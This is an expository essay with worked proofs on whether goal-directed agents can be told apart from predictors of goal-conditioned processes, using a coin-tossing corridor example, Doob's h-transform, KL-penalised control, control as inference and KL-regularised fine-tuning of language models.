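# Telling goal-directed agents apart from predictors of goal-conditioned processes

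## The question, and the ideas it needs

A goal-directed agent selects its outputs because of their expected effect on whether some outcome comes about, as when a chess player picks a move to bring about checkmate. Other systems only forecast. They take the past of a process, assume that it will end in a certain outcome, and estimate its next step. These forecasts can look much like choices, and carrying them out may produce behaviour that matches an agent's step for step. Probability theory, the philosophy of mind and research on artificial intelligence all bear on whether any test can tell the two kinds of system apart.

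Random behaviour can look goal-directed when someone selects it by its outcome. Suppose people in a long corridor each toss a fair coin once a second, stepping right on heads and left on tails. A door stands two steps to the right of the starting line. An editor films 16,000 of these walkers for four seconds each and keeps only the clips that end with the walker at the door. Four of the 16 equally likely sequences of tosses end there (three heads and one tail, in any order), so about 4,000 clips survive. In three quarters of them, the first step is towards the door. In the rest, the walker steps away, turns round and takes three steps straight to it. The coins were fair throughout, and only the editor had any interest in the door, but a viewer who didn't know about the editing would say that the walkers wanted to reach it and corrected their mistakes.

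### Four things that look alike

The surviving clips are samples from a goal-conditioned process, which is a reference process restricted to the runs that reach a given endpoint, or reweighted towards them. Here the reference process is the fair-coin walk with no goal imposed. A goal-conditioned process is a mathematical object, a collection of runs with a probability for each, and it computes nothing.

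A goal-conditioned predictor is a system that forecasts such a process. *Bayesian Intent Prediction in Object Tracking Using Bridging Distributions* (2015) describes one for tracking vessels and pointing hands. The tracker only forecasts a vessel's path, which the crew chooses. It treats the path so far as the beginning of a random path that must end at the intended destination. It builds one such model for each possible destination, calculates how likely the observed track is under each, and uses those likelihoods to estimate the destination and future positions.

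Now suppose someone fixes the destination as a certain harbour and connects the tracker to the rudder. The tracker forecasts the heading of a vessel bound for that harbour, and the rudder turns to it. The tracker is now an acting predictor, though its calculation is the same as before. An autopilot that works out how probable arrival would be for each heading it could take, and then takes the heading with the highest probability, is a goal-directed agent. The two may steer alike in ordinary conditions, but they need not. If most vessels that reach the harbour detour past a lighthouse, the tracker will forecast the detour and the rudder will follow it, but nothing in the autopilot's calculation favours going that way.

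The question is how to tell a goal-directed agent apart from each of the two predictors. The acting predictor is harder to distinguish because it acts on the world just as an agent does. A predictor whose forecasts nobody carries out is outwardly easy to tell from an agent, but it is unclear whether its inner workings already include those of an agent. How an agent's runs relate to the goal-conditioned process itself has to be settled more by proof than by testing.

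The answer matters for AI because language models learn by predicting text, and people disagree about whether a good enough predictor becomes an agent. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein look for beliefs, desires and intentions in such models' internal representations and dispositions to act. This kind of evidence can settle the disagreement only if predictors and agents differ in these respects.

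### The concepts, with the walkers as examples

The fair-coin walk is a Markov process, meaning the probabilities of the next step depend only on the present state (here, the walker's position). A walker who refused to visit the same spot twice would break this rule, because the next step would depend on the whole route so far.

Conditioning on a later event means keeping only the runs in which the event happens and recomputing every earlier probability among those runs. The physicist Erwin Schrödinger worked through an example in a 1931 paper, which Chetrite, Muratore-Ginanneschi and Schwieger (2021) translate into English in *E. Schrödinger's 1931 paper "On the Reversal of the Laws of Nature"*. He lets a diffusing particle start many times from one point, selects the runs that end at a second point, and asks where the particle was in between. He multiplies the chance of going from the start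 to the intermediate place by the chance of going from there to the end, then divides by the chance of the whole trip. For the walkers, the chance of a first step to the right is 1/2, the chance of ending at the door from there is 3/8, and the chance of ending at the door from the starting line is 1/4. So the conditioned chance of a first step to the right is (1/2 × 3/8) ÷ 1/4 = 3/4, which agrees with the count of the clips. The filter only discards the runs that miss the door. The door does not pull the walkers toward it, and nothing runs backwards in time.

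The same clips can be produced without a filter if each walker flips a loaded coin whose bias depends on the walker's position and the time left. The chance of heads is 3/4 at the start, 2/3 after a first step to the right, 1 after a first step to the left, and so on. Doob's h-transform is the rule that sets these biases, and with them every walker arrives. *Self-interacting processes via Doob conditioning* (2025) describes the resulting trajectories as equivalent to the original ones filtered for the condition.

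A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior* describes two tic-tac-toe players that make the same moves under the usual rules. One searches through the possible continuations for the best move, and the other looks up its move in a giant table. If someone reverses the rules so that three in a row loses, the searching player adapts but the table player keeps making its old moves. Whether the two ever had the same policy therefore depends on whether the rules of the game count as part of the situation. A policy also covers far more than any recording of behavior. According to *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025), an observer who has a system's policy knows how it would respond to any number of different input sequences, including ones that never occur.

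KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) measures how far one probability distribution P departs from another, Q. The formula is

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ [P(x)/Q(x)],

where the sum runs over all outcomes x and the result is in bits. It is zero only when P and Q are equal, and infinite if P allows something that Q rules out, such as walking through a wall. For the first toss alone, the 3/4 coin departs from the fair one by about 0.19 bits. Over a whole clip the figure is exactly 2 bits, as one would expect from a filter that keeps one run in four. Hu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous-Time Modeling of Destination-Constrained Dynamic Systems via Doob's h-Transform*, who model movers with a known destination, such as a landing aircraft, prove that conditioning is the most economical change of this kind. Among all processes with the required distribution of endpoints, theirs has the smallest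 KL divergence from the unconstrained one. The filtered walkers, likewise, depart from fair coin-tossing no more than arriving at the door demands.

The last distinction is between observing, which is seeing that a variable has a certain value, and intervening, which is setting that value from outside. In the surviving clips, a walker whose first step goes left always ends at the door, because the editor discarded the clips of walkers who stepped left and ended elsewhere. But if we push a live walker one step to the left in place of his first toss, he goes on tossing a fair coin, and his chance of being at the door three seconds later is 1/8. A loaded-coin walker pushed the same way gets there every time. So the two mechanisms produce identical films but respond differently to the same push.

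### Two views of what a goal is

The loaded-coin walker recovers from shoves, and its biases depend at every point on its chance of reaching the door. But a clerk could have worked out those biases in advance, in which case the walker only looks them up. People who agree on all these facts can still disagree about whether the walker is trying to reach the door, because they disagree about what it is to have a goal.

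On one view, goals are a way of describing behaviour, justified by how well the description predicts. The best-known version comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, whose *Intentional Systems* (1971) asks how one might predict a chess computer's moves. From the physical stance, one traces the currents through the circuits. From the design stance, one assumes that the program works as written and works through its instructions. Neither is feasible in practice against a strong machine, so an opponent falls back on the intentional stance, which means ascribing information and goals to the machine and working out its most rational move. This is a practical decision, and one can drop the stance when repairing the machine.

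The intentional stance might seem to apply to anything, even a lectern, which behaves exactly like something that wants to stay where it is. In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) replies that the stance adds nothing there, since everyone already knew that the lectern would stay put. He also insists that, although an observer is free to adopt the stance or not, its success or failure is an objective fact. He argues that even Martians who could predict every human movement from physics would miss a real pattern if they did not see people as having beliefs and desires. The stance has mixed success with the walkers. Someone who expects the filmed walkers to head for the door predicts their first step better than someone who knows only that the coins are fair, but the same expectation is useless for predicting what the next person to enter the corridor will do.

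*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because behavioural measures depend on prior assumptions about goals and agents, and searches inside a system depend on how one interprets its internal states. Dennett is less sceptical, since he thinks the success of the intentional stance can be measured.

On the rival view, whether a system has a goal depends on the causes inside it. Block defends a view of this type about intelligence in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*. He holds that two systems could behave alike under all actual and possible inputs, and one of them could still be wholly unintelligent because of the way it processes information. Extending this view to goals takes a further but small step, and Okasha (2022) comes close to taking it in *Goal Attributions in Biology*. He thinks that behaviour leaves the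 goal of a process badly underdetermined, and that if goals are objective at all, the processes that have them must share something in their internal mechanism. His best candidate is an inner state that represents the end state and helps to cause the behaviour, though he doubts that this will cover everything biologists call goal-directed. As a caution, he describes *Portia* spiders, which make long detours around obstacles to reach their prey, losing sight of it on the way, and seem to have planned the route. Experiments have shown that they follow a rule of thumb about horizontal lines in their field of view.

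The word "because" makes the definition of a goal-directed agent a claim about inner causes. The disagreement with Dennett is easy to overstate, though, since he argues that for versatile systems his own criterion severely constrains what can be inside. A simple thermostat could equally regulate the water in a tank, but as it gains more senses and more ways of acting on the room, it becomes harder to find any other job that its internal organisation would fit. McGregor and colleagues likewise treat a mechanistic description and a description in terms of goals and beliefs as two explanations of the same behaviour, not as competing hypotheses. Both sides can also use a system's behaviour in new conditions as evidence. Sourbut (2022), in *Breaking Down Goal-Directed Behaviour*, suggests that people give different mechanisms the same name because they mostly see them in their usual environments,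 where the differences seldom show.

### Marks of purpose, and what a tester can get at

The tests that people think of first, persistence and plasticity, are much older than language models. Lee and McShea (2020), in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, trace them to mid-twentieth-century philosophers such as Gerd Sommerhoff and Ernest Nagel. Persistence is the ability to return to a course toward the goal after being diverted. For example, a homing torpedo may follow the noise of passing whales, then turn back toward its target ship once they have gone. Plasticity is the ability to reach the same goal by many routes and from many starting points, as when the torpedo finds the ship whether it comes from the south or the west. *Mind Everywhere* lists both among the signs of an agent, and *From the logic of coordination to goal-directed reasoning* applies persistence to artificial systems.

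A marble in a bowl is a well-known problem for behavioural tests of goal-directedness, because it comes to rest at the bottom from any point on the side and after any knock. The filtered walkers are a harder case. They reach the door by four different routes and always recover from a wrong first step. Lee and McShea measure persistence by how much more likely than chance an entity is to move towards the goal after a perturbation, and they hold that the nature of the perturbation does not matter. After a wrong first step, the filtered walkers always move towards the door, while the probability by chance is one half, so they get the highest possible score. Lee and McShea do say that their scores cannot by themselves decide whether a system is goal-directed, and the walkers are an example of this.

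But a single shove in the corridor would have exposed the trick. How strongly a sign of purpose counts as evidence depends on what the tester is allowed to do, so it helps to distinguish three levels of access.

At the first level, the tester sees only trajectories, which are recordings of what the system did in its ordinary surroundings. The tester may not know whether someone has filtered the recordings.

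At the second level, the tester intervenes on the system and its surroundings. Okasha discusses freshwater plankton that change their depth during the day. In nature, light varies together with other things that matter to them, such as the danger from predators, so observation alone cannot show which of these the plankton respond to. Experimenters can separate them with artificial lamps, and they find that light is the main cue. Okasha also describes a test by the psychologist Anthony Dickinson. After a rat has learned to press a lever for a reward, the experimenter conditions it to find the reward unattractive. If the rat still presses the lever, Dickinson calls the behaviour a habit. In a second test, the experimenter makes the reward depend on a different action and checks whether the rat can learn the change, though Okasha finds this test too strict. A tester who could try every possible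 input as often as necessary would learn the system's whole policy, but on Block's view that might still leave the question open.

At the third level, the tester examines the system's internals. With a neural network, this usually means training a probe, a small model that reads specific information from the network's activations. The tester may also alter those activations, which is another kind of intervention but requires access to the internals. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) works at all three levels. It compares a language-model agent's trajectories with the best possible policy, changes the agent's environment in controlled ways, and uses probes to recover the agent's position, the goal's location and multi-step action plans. A system that predicts goal-directed movement well would need much of the same information,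 so finding it inside a network does not show what the network uses it for.

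## Proof that conditioning on an endpoint equals optimal control

A short calculation with Bayes' rule shows that the loaded coins in the corridor produce the same runs as the edited film. A second calculation shows that, under one measure of effort, no other method of getting every walker to the door takes less effort. The runs that an editor selects are therefore also the runs of an optimal controller, meaning a system that steers a process to a required end with the least effort.

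### From a filter to a rule for each step

Count a step to the right as +1 and a step to the left as −1. The walker starts at 0, takes four steps, and has to end at +2, where the door is. Let h(x,t) be the probability that a fair-coin walker who stands at x after t steps ends at the door. After the fourth step, h is 1 at the door and 0 everywhere else. At any earlier moment it is the average of h over the places the next step can lead to:

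h(x,t) = Σ P(x'|x) h(x',t+1),

where P(x'|x) is the reference probability of stepping from x to x', here one half for each neighbour. Working backwards from the end fills in every value.

Now suppose that the run succeeds. Bayes' rule gives each step its new probability, by the same multiplication and division that Schrödinger used:

P_h(x'|x) = P(x'|x) h(x',t+1) / h(x,t).

This is Doob's h-transform. It relies on the fair-coin walk being a Markov process, and the new probabilities add up to 1 because of the backward recursion for h. The table below lists them for the four-step walk, and we will use its last column shortly.

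| Steps taken | Position | h | Chance that the next step goes right, given success | −log₂ h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 2 |
| 1 | +1 | 3/8 | 2/3 | 1.42 |
| 1 | −1 | 1/8 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | +2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1/4 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | +3 | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | +1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |

The probability of a whole run is the product of the conditioned probabilities along it. Every intermediate h appears once in the numerator and once in the denominator, so these cancel and leave the run's original probability times h(end)/h(start). Each of the four runs that reach the door had probability 1/16 and now has 1/16 ÷ 1/4 = 1/4, and every other run has probability 0, exactly as in the film. *Self-interacting processes via Doob conditioning* uses the same cancellation for the general case and notes that filtering is wasteful by comparison. If the door were forty steps away and the walkers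 had only forty steps, the editor would have to film about a trillion of them for each usable clip.

Many entries in the table look purposeful. A walker with no step to spare always goes right, and one who has overshot to +3 turns back. These entries let a loaded-coin walker recover from a shove, but they come only from sorting random walks by where they ended, so persistence cannot distinguish such a process from an agent.

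The correction is undefined wherever the walker can no longer reach the door. If the walker is shoved to −2 after two steps, for example, h is zero and the transform's formula divides zero by zero. A real agent there would still do something, perhaps get as close to the door as it could.

### The cheapest way to arrive

Let P(ω) be the probability of a run ω under fair coins and P*(ω) its probability in the film. Let Q be any process that reaches the door with probability 1, including one with a memory, a plan or a fixed route. We define the penalty for steering as the KL divergence D(Q‖P), which measures how much the distribution of runs under Q differs from the distribution under fair coins.

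On every run that reaches the door, P = h(start) × P*, because filtering only rescales the surviving runs. Q never produces any other kind of run, so we can substitute this into the definition of the divergence:

D(Q‖P) = Σ Q log(Q/P) = Σ Q log(Q/P*) + log[1/h(start)] = D(Q‖P*) − log h(start).

The last term does not depend on Q, and D(Q‖P*) is never negative and is zero only when Q equals P*. So among walks that are sure to arrive, the conditioned walk uniquely minimizes the control cost. Its cost is −log h(start), which here is log 4, or 2 bits. A walker who always goes right, right, right, left has a cost of 4 bits. One who always steps right first, then chooses evenly among the three successful continuations, has a cost of 2.42 bits. In both cases the excess over 2 bits is the divergence from the conditioned walk. *Beyond Fixed Horizons* (Christensen, Kallsen and colleagues, 2025) proves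 the same identity for continuous processes that stop at a random time, with a cost that covers elapsed time as well as steering.

This counts as a control problem because the divergence between two distributions over runs is an expected sum with one term per step. Each term measures how far the coin Q uses at that toss is from fair. It is 0 for a fair coin and 1 bit for a two-headed coin. For the conditioned walker, the terms average 0.19 bits on the first toss, 0.31 on the second, 0.5 on the third and 1 on the last, for a total of 2 bits.

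Control theorists solve such problems by dynamic programming, which means finding the best decision at the last step first and working backwards. Let V(x,t) be the least expected cost still to pay from position x after t steps. It must satisfy

V(x,t) = min over q of Σ q(x') { log[q(x')/P(x'|x)] + V(x',t+1) },

where q is the controller's choice of probabilities for the next step. Suppose that V = −log h already holds one step later. Then the sum to be minimised equals D(q‖P_h) − log h(x,t), which is smallest when q is the h-transform, and the minimum is −log h(x,t). At the final moment V is zero at the door and infinite elsewhere, which is also −log h. So the equation V = −log h holds at the end and passes back through every earlier step. In the language of rewards instead of costs, the value function is log h.

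The last column of the table therefore lists the minimum remaining cost in each state. A good first step lowers it from 2 bits to 1.42, and a bad one raises it to 3. A planner who computes these costs backwards from the door does the same arithmetic, up to a logarithm, as a statistician who computes success probabilities that way. Their intermediate quantities agree as well as their behaviour, so finding h inside a system would not show whether the system plans or predicts.

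### Continuous noise

The same result holds for a diffusion, the continuous version of a random walk. In a short time dt a diffusing particle at x moves by b(x)dt, its drift, plus a random kick with mean zero and variance σ²dt. Conditioning on an endpoint multiplies the probability of landing at x' by h(x')/h(x), which for small steps is close to the exponential of (x' − x) times the gradient of log h. Multiplying a Gaussian by such an exponential leaves its variance alone and shifts its mean by the variance times the gradient. So conditioning adds a drift and changes nothing else:

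added drift = σ² ∇ log h(x,t).

In the control problem, a controller adds a push σu to the drift. The KL divergence between the pushed and unpushed steps is ½u²dt (with natural logarithms, which the formulas use from here on), so penalizing KL divergence means penalizing the square of the push. Park, Choi and colleagues (2024) derive the h-transform from this quadratic penalty in *Stochastic Optimal Control for Diffusion Bridges in Function Spaces*. The equation for the minimum penalty V is nonlinear and usually hard to solve, but substituting V = −log h turns it into the linear equation that averages h backwards in time. The best push is u = σ∇ log h, which gives the same added drift as the filter. Their proof covers infinitely many dimensions, where a "position" can be a whole curve or an image.

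For a particle with no drift of its own that must be at y at time T, the formula gives (y − x)/(T − t), the distance left divided by the time left. This is the speed needed to arrive exactly on time, recomputed at every instant. Schrödinger had already proved in his 1931 paper, which Chetrite and colleagues translate, that the average position of such particles moves at constant velocity. Likewise, the filmed walkers in the corridor advance half a step per second on average, although no single walker can move at that speed.

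σ has dropped out of (y − x)/(T − t), and the particle's own drift can drop out too. In *Conditioned diffusion processes with an absorbing boundary condition*, Monthus and Mazzolo (2022) condition a particle with constant drift on hitting a boundary at a chosen time, and the original drift does not appear in the formula for the conditioned motion. In the corridor, suppose the reference coin landed heads with probability 3/4. Every run to the door would still contain three heads and one tail, so the four runs would still be equally likely and the film would not change. But the minimum steering needed to guarantee reaching the door would fall from 2 bits to 1.25, because a walker with this coin reaches the door more often without help. One therefore cannot measure how much the walkers were steered from recordings of successful runs, unless one already knows what they would have done unsteered.

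Chemists now use the equivalence to simulate rare events. In *Rare Event Analysis via Stochastic Optimal Control*, Du, He and colleagues (2026) study events such as protein folding, which are so rare that an ordinary simulation may never produce one. Their h is the probability that the molecule reaches the product state before it returns to the starting state. They train a network to estimate h, and steer the simulation with the drift it implies. The largest system they treat is a small protein in water, with thousands of atoms. The method relies on the fact that the exact drift would give runs with the same distribution as the rare unsteered runs that succeed. Chemists can therefore use a controller with a target to learn how a molecule without one behaves when it happens to reach the product state.

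*Computational Doob's h-transforms for Online Filtering of Discretely Observed Diffusions* (Chopin, Fulop et al., 2023) uses the same drift for a forecasting task, tracking a hidden process from occasional noisy measurements. The drift guides simulated particles towards the next measurement. When measurements are very precise or very surprising, this can be orders of magnitude more efficient than simulating particles without this guidance and discarding most of them.

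### Goals that are a matter of degree

Few goals are all or nothing. The soft version of conditioning multiplies each run's probability by exp(R), where R is a reward for how the run ends, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. For example, if R is log 9 at the door and 0 elsewhere, the editor could keep every clip that ends at the door and a random one in nine of the rest. Of 16,000 clips, the editor would keep about 4,000 that end at the door and about 1,333 that don't, so three quarters of the kept clips would show arrivals.

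The h-transform still applies, except that h(x,t) is now the expected value of exp(R) from x onwards. At the start, h is 3, and the first step goes right with probability 2/3. After a wrong first step, the walker turns back with probability 3/4 instead of with certainty. At −2 after two steps, where the strict version was undefined, h is 1 and the walker goes left or right with equal probability, so an observer might well say that he has given up.

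The optimality proof needs only one more term. For any process Q, with E_Q[R] its expected reward,

E_Q[R] − D(Q‖P) = log h(start) − D(Q‖P*).

The reweighted process is therefore the one that maximises expected reward minus a penalty for steering, and the maximum is log h(start). For the walker this is log 3, or about 1.10, which is an expected reward of 1.65 minus a penalty of 0.55. If the penalty is multiplied by λ, the weights become exp(R/λ), so a large λ leaves the walk almost fair and a small λ makes arrival nearly certain. Strict conditioning is the special case where R is zero at the endpoint and minus infinity everywhere else.

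Chopin and colleagues' measurements are also soft conditions. Each measurement makes some particle positions more likely than others without fixing the position, and its log-likelihood takes the place of R. Uncertain evidence about how a run ends therefore enters these equations in the same way as a graded reward for how it ends, so a forecaster with the evidence and an agent with the reward arrive at the same probabilities.

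The equivalence also holds for conditions on the whole route, as long as the state includes whatever the condition depends on. *Self-interacting processes via Doob conditioning* treats conditions on how much time a walker spends in each place. The process that best meets these conditions has step probabilities that depend on where the walker has already been. This dependence follows from the same conditioning, though an observer could mistake it for memory used to carry out a plan.

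### How the result came about

Schrödinger was looking for a classical counterpart to quantum mechanics, where probabilities come from a product of two quantities. He found one in diffusing particles observed at two times. Between the observations, the particles' density is the product of a solution of the ordinary diffusion equation and a solution of the same equation run backwards in time. For a fixed starting point, the backward solution is h up to a constant factor.

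Schrödinger's more general problem explains why KL divergence is the right penalty. Suppose a large number N of particles start from a known distribution and end in a surprising one. Many migrations could connect the two, and he looked for the most probable. As Chetrite and colleagues explain in their commentary, the probability of a given migration shrinks roughly like exp(−N × D), where D is its KL divergence from the expected one. Finding the most probable migration therefore means minimising the divergence, which is also what the controller does.

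Schrödinger also saw that the result could look purposeful. Suppose an observer finds a solution evenly mixed, later finds the particles strongly concentrated in one spot, and knows that nobody interfered in between. The most probable history is then diffusion in reverse, with particles flowing steadily towards the place where they are already crowded. He warned against reading this as a tendency of diffusion, since the conclusion depends on knowing the final state.

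Doob (1957), in *Conditional brownian motion and the boundary limits of harmonic functions*, defined the transform in general form while studying how harmonic functions behave near a region's boundary. For a broad class of positive functions h, he multiplied the transition density of Brownian motion by h at the new point and divided it by h at the old one. He proved that for each of the simplest functions in this class, almost every path ends at the same boundary point.

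Control theorists reached the formula by taking logarithms. In *Exit Probabilities and Optimal Stochastic Control*, Fleming (1978) wanted to estimate how likely a system with weak noise is to leave a region through a particular part of its boundary. He showed that minus the logarithm of a positive solution of the linear equation for such probabilities is the least cost in a control problem. The controller sets the drift, and the cost penalizes departures from the natural drift and exits through the wrong part of the boundary. In *On a stochastic control problem with exit constraints*, Day (1980) prohibited some exits instead of penalizing them, and found that the logarithm of an exit probability solves that problem too.

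In the mid-2000s Bert Kappen and Emanuel Todorov turned the transformation into an engineering method. Kappen worked with diffusions and computed the best control as an average over random paths. Todorov worked with processes that move in steps, where the controller picks the next-state probabilities directly and is penalized by their KL divergence from the reference, as the walkers are here. Monthus and Mazzolo think the connection between conditioning and control is already present in Schrödinger's paper. Machine learning researchers have since used this connection too. *Foundations of Schrödinger Bridges for Generative Modeling* (Tang, 2026) uses the least-divergence bridge between two distributions as a common framework for methods that turn random noise into images and other data.

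### What the proof takes for granted

The equivalence is meaningful only relative to a reference process fixed in advance, because any behaviour is optimal relative to itself. If the walker's default is defined as "right, right, right, left", a walker who does exactly that reaches the door without any steering. The choice of reference is obvious for coins but much less obvious for a ship or a person, and two observers who choose differently can disagree about whether there was any steering to explain.

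The KL penalty is also a strong assumption, and many competent agents do not satisfy it. The harbour autopilot, for example, always takes the heading with the best chance of arrival. At the start of the corridor it would step right every time, whereas a quarter of the walkers in the film step left. Another example is a walker who incurs the same penalty for each toss he rigs, however heavily he rigs it. His best policy is to leave the coin fair until a wrong toss would put the door out of reach, and only then to rig it. He always arrives, but his first step goes left half the time. With enough clips, an observer could distinguish the autopilot, this walker and the walkers in the film from one another. The theorem therefore matches the filter to only one kind of agent, whose penalty for departing from the reference process is the KL divergence.

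The acting predictor reproduces the film only if it samples each step from the probabilities it forecasts. If it always takes the most likely step, its first step is always to the right, and it no longer behaves like the process it predicts.

The equivalence also requires that the controller can change the probabilities of every random step. If wind determined the walker's second step, conditioning on the endpoint would still favor trajectories with helpful gusts, but the walker could not make those gusts more likely.

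When these conditions hold, the two distributions over runs are identical, and so is the distribution of anything calculated from the runs. A test that uses only recordings therefore has the same chance of reaching each verdict for the filtered process as for the optimal controller, whatever it measures and however many recordings it uses. This rules out telling the two apart at the lowest level of access, but the result does not extend to higher levels. The editor, the clerk with his table of biases, the planner who minimises cost and the acting predictor all produce these runs, each by a different cause. The proof also covers only one corridor with one door and one coin. If someone moves the door, the clerk's table goes out of date while the planner adapts, like the two tic-tac-toe players under reversed rules.

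## Proof that planning can be written as inference, and where the match fails

In the corridor, the walker could load every coin. Most agents have less control. A sailor, for example, chooses the heading but not the wind. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which systems learn from numerical rewards, therefore distinguish the policy, which the agent can change, from the dynamics, the fixed probabilities of each next state given the present state and the action. When the agent can change only the policy, conditioning on a good outcome still gives the same result as planning for it if the dynamics are deterministic, but generally not if they are random.

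### Turning a reward into an event

Control as inference means finding a policy by computing which actions are probable given that the outcome is good. The standard account is by Sergey Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*. Let r(s,a) be the reward for taking action a in state s. Levine adds a yes-or-no variable O to every step, called an optimality variable, and gives "yes" the probability

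P(O = 1 | s, a) = exp(r(s,a)).

For this to be a probability, rewards must be zero or negative, which one can arrange by subtracting the largest possible reward from all of them. A reward of 0 then makes "yes" certain, −1 makes it 37% likely and −4 makes it 2% likely. If the film editor keeps only the clips in which every variable comes up "yes", the result is the soft conditioning of the previous section, with rewards at every step:

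P(run | every O = 1) ∝ P(run) × exp(total reward),

where ∝ means "is proportional to" and P(run) comes from the dynamics together with a prior policy, usually one that makes all actions equally likely. This distribution over runs is the posterior.

To read a policy from it, let β(s,a) be the probability that the rest of the run survives if it starts with action a in state s, and let β(s) be the average of β(s,a) over the prior policy. Bayes' rule gives

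P(a | s, success from here on) = prior(a|s) × β(s,a) / β(s).

This is the h-transform applied to actions, with β in place of h. As before, taking logarithms of the probabilities gives a planner's values, Q(s,a) = log β(s,a) for an action and V(s) = log β(s) for a state. V is a soft maximum of the Q values, close to the largest of them when rewards are large.

The success in these formulas need not be an observable event. Sergey Levine points out that deleting the optimality variables and attaching the weight exp(r) directly to each step gives the same answers.

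### An exact match when nothing is left to chance

Suppose a driver chooses between two roads with certain rewards of −1 and −2. The exponentials of these rewards give the roads weights of 0.37 and 0.14, so the posterior probability of the better road is 0.73. If the driver samples a road with the posterior probabilities, the resulting journeys follow the posterior distribution over journeys.

The same holds for any number of steps. The posterior probability of a run is a product of two kinds of factor: the probability of each action given success, and the probability of each next state given the action and success. If every action leads to exactly one next state, conditioning on success does not change the second kind of factor. The posterior is therefore the distribution of runs produced by following the derived policy in the real environment. *Incoherence in goal-conditioned autoregressive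 models* (Karwowski and Douglas, 2025) states as a proposition that, under deterministic dynamics, runs conditioned on the goal have the same distribution as runs of the policy conditioned step by step.

The derived policy maximises expected reward minus the KL divergence from the prior policy, as in the previous section. With a uniform prior, this objective also rewards the agent for keeping its choices random. Ordinary planning, in which the driver always takes the better road, is the limit as the weight on the KL penalty shrinks to zero.

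### What conditioning does to luck

Now replace the second road with a gamble that yields 0 or −4 with equal chance. It still averages −2, and the safe road still yields −1. The editor keeps 37% of the safe runs. It also keeps all the gambles that yield 0 and 2% of those that yield −4, which is 51% of gambles overall. With a uniform prior, the gamble has posterior probability 0.51 ÷ (0.51 + 0.37) = 0.58, so the derived policy favours it despite its lower average.

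This happens because conditioning on success also changes the chance of each outcome given the action. In the surviving runs, 98% of gambles pay off, because conditioning has removed nearly all the losing ones. The coin is still fair when the agent acts, but an agent that relied on these runs would behave as if it had some control over the coin, which is how Sergey Levine diagnoses the problem.

| Rule for choosing | Chance of the risky action | Average reward when carried out |
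|---|---|---|
| Uniform prior | 0.50 | −1.50 |
| Plain conditioning on success | 0.58 | −1.58 |
| Conditioning with the dynamics held fixed | 0.27 | −1.27 |
| Always the safe action | 0 | −1.00 |

The surviving runs average −0.46, but a system that takes its policy from them gets −1.58, which is worse than choosing at random.

In general, the two calculations differ in how they value an action with an uncertain result:

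plain conditioning: Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + log E[exp V(s')]

planning: Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + E[V(s')],

where s' is the next state and E is the average over the dynamics. For the gamble, the first rule gives −0.67 and the second gives −2. In an average of exponentials, one good outcome can outweigh any number of terrible ones. If the bad result were −1,000 instead of −4, the first value would fall only to −0.69, while the second would fall to −500.

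Levine's remedy is to hold the dynamics fixed and vary only the policy, looking for the one whose runs in the real environment have the smallest KL divergence from the posterior. This is variational inference, which approximates an awkward distribution by the nearest member of a more convenient family. The calculation then produces E[V], the gamble counts as −2, and the safe action gets probability 0.73, as it did with two certain roads. But the match is no longer exact, because even the best policy's runs have a divergence of 0.56 (in natural logarithms) from the posterior, whereas the divergence was zero when both roads were certain.

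Stronger conditioning makes the two answers differ more. With all rewards multiplied by four, plain conditioning assigns probability 0.96 to the gamble, while the version with fixed dynamics assigns probability 0.98 to the safe action.

Whether plain conditioning gives the wrong answer depends on the agent's goal. If the agent only wanted to survive the edit, gambling would be right, since 51% of gambles survive and only 37% of safe runs do. Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues (2024), in *What type of inference is planning?*, treat the difference as an attitude to risk. Their planner maximises (1/λ) log E[exp(λR)], where R is the total reward. As λ approaches zero, this becomes the average reward, and larger values of λ favour long shots. In the two-action example, the planner switches from the safe action to the gamble when λ passes about 0.61. Plain conditioning corresponds to λ = 1, so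 it picks the gamble. They conclude that planning is a distinct type of inference, which sums over outcomes but maximises over policies, and that the types earlier researchers used for planning are adequate only where the environment has little randomness.

For a yes-or-no goal, plain conditioning can be a better rule than maximizing expected value. If the reward is 0 for arriving and minus infinity for failing, log E[exp V] is the log of the probability of arriving, which is a sensible way to compare headings. E[V] is minus infinity for every heading with any chance of failing, so it cannot rank them.

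So an acting predictor that conditions on success in a random environment may behave just like a risk-seeking agent. But someone who knows that the coin is fair can tell the edited film from the records of any honest player, because no choice of actions can make a fair coin win 98% of the time. In the corridor, the controller could bias every coin, so no one could ever tell the two apart from recordings.

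Other ways of writing planning as inference avoid the tilt by changing what is inferred. *MDP Planning as Policy Inference* (Tolpin, 2026) gives each complete policy a probability proportional to the exponential of its expected reward, and simulates the environment's random moves forward without conditioning on them. For a single choice, this agrees with the fixed-dynamics answer, but the two can differ when choices repeat. Suppose one action ends the task with reward 1, while the other earns nothing and returns the agent to the same choice with probability 0.9. Tolpin's method picks the ending action with probability 0.73. The fixed-dynamics method picks it with probability 0.22, because it also counts the randomness of each repeated choice as reward. Both methods are inference and neither changes the environment's probabilities, but they favor opposite actions.

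### One trained system, two descriptions

The exact match does apply to a common way of training language models. Developers first train a model to predict text, then fine-tune it with a reward that reflects human preferences, while penalising it for drifting away from the original. If π₀ is the original model, π the tuned one and r(x) the reward for a text x, the aim is to maximise

E[r(x)] − β D(π‖π₀),

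where β sets the strength of the penalty and the average is over texts from π. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, prove that the best possible π is

π*(x) = π₀(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is a Bayesian posterior, with the original model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. Suppose a model answers politely one time in five and polite answers earn log 16 more reward than rude ones. With β = 1, the odds of politeness rise sixteenfold, from 1:4 to 4:1.

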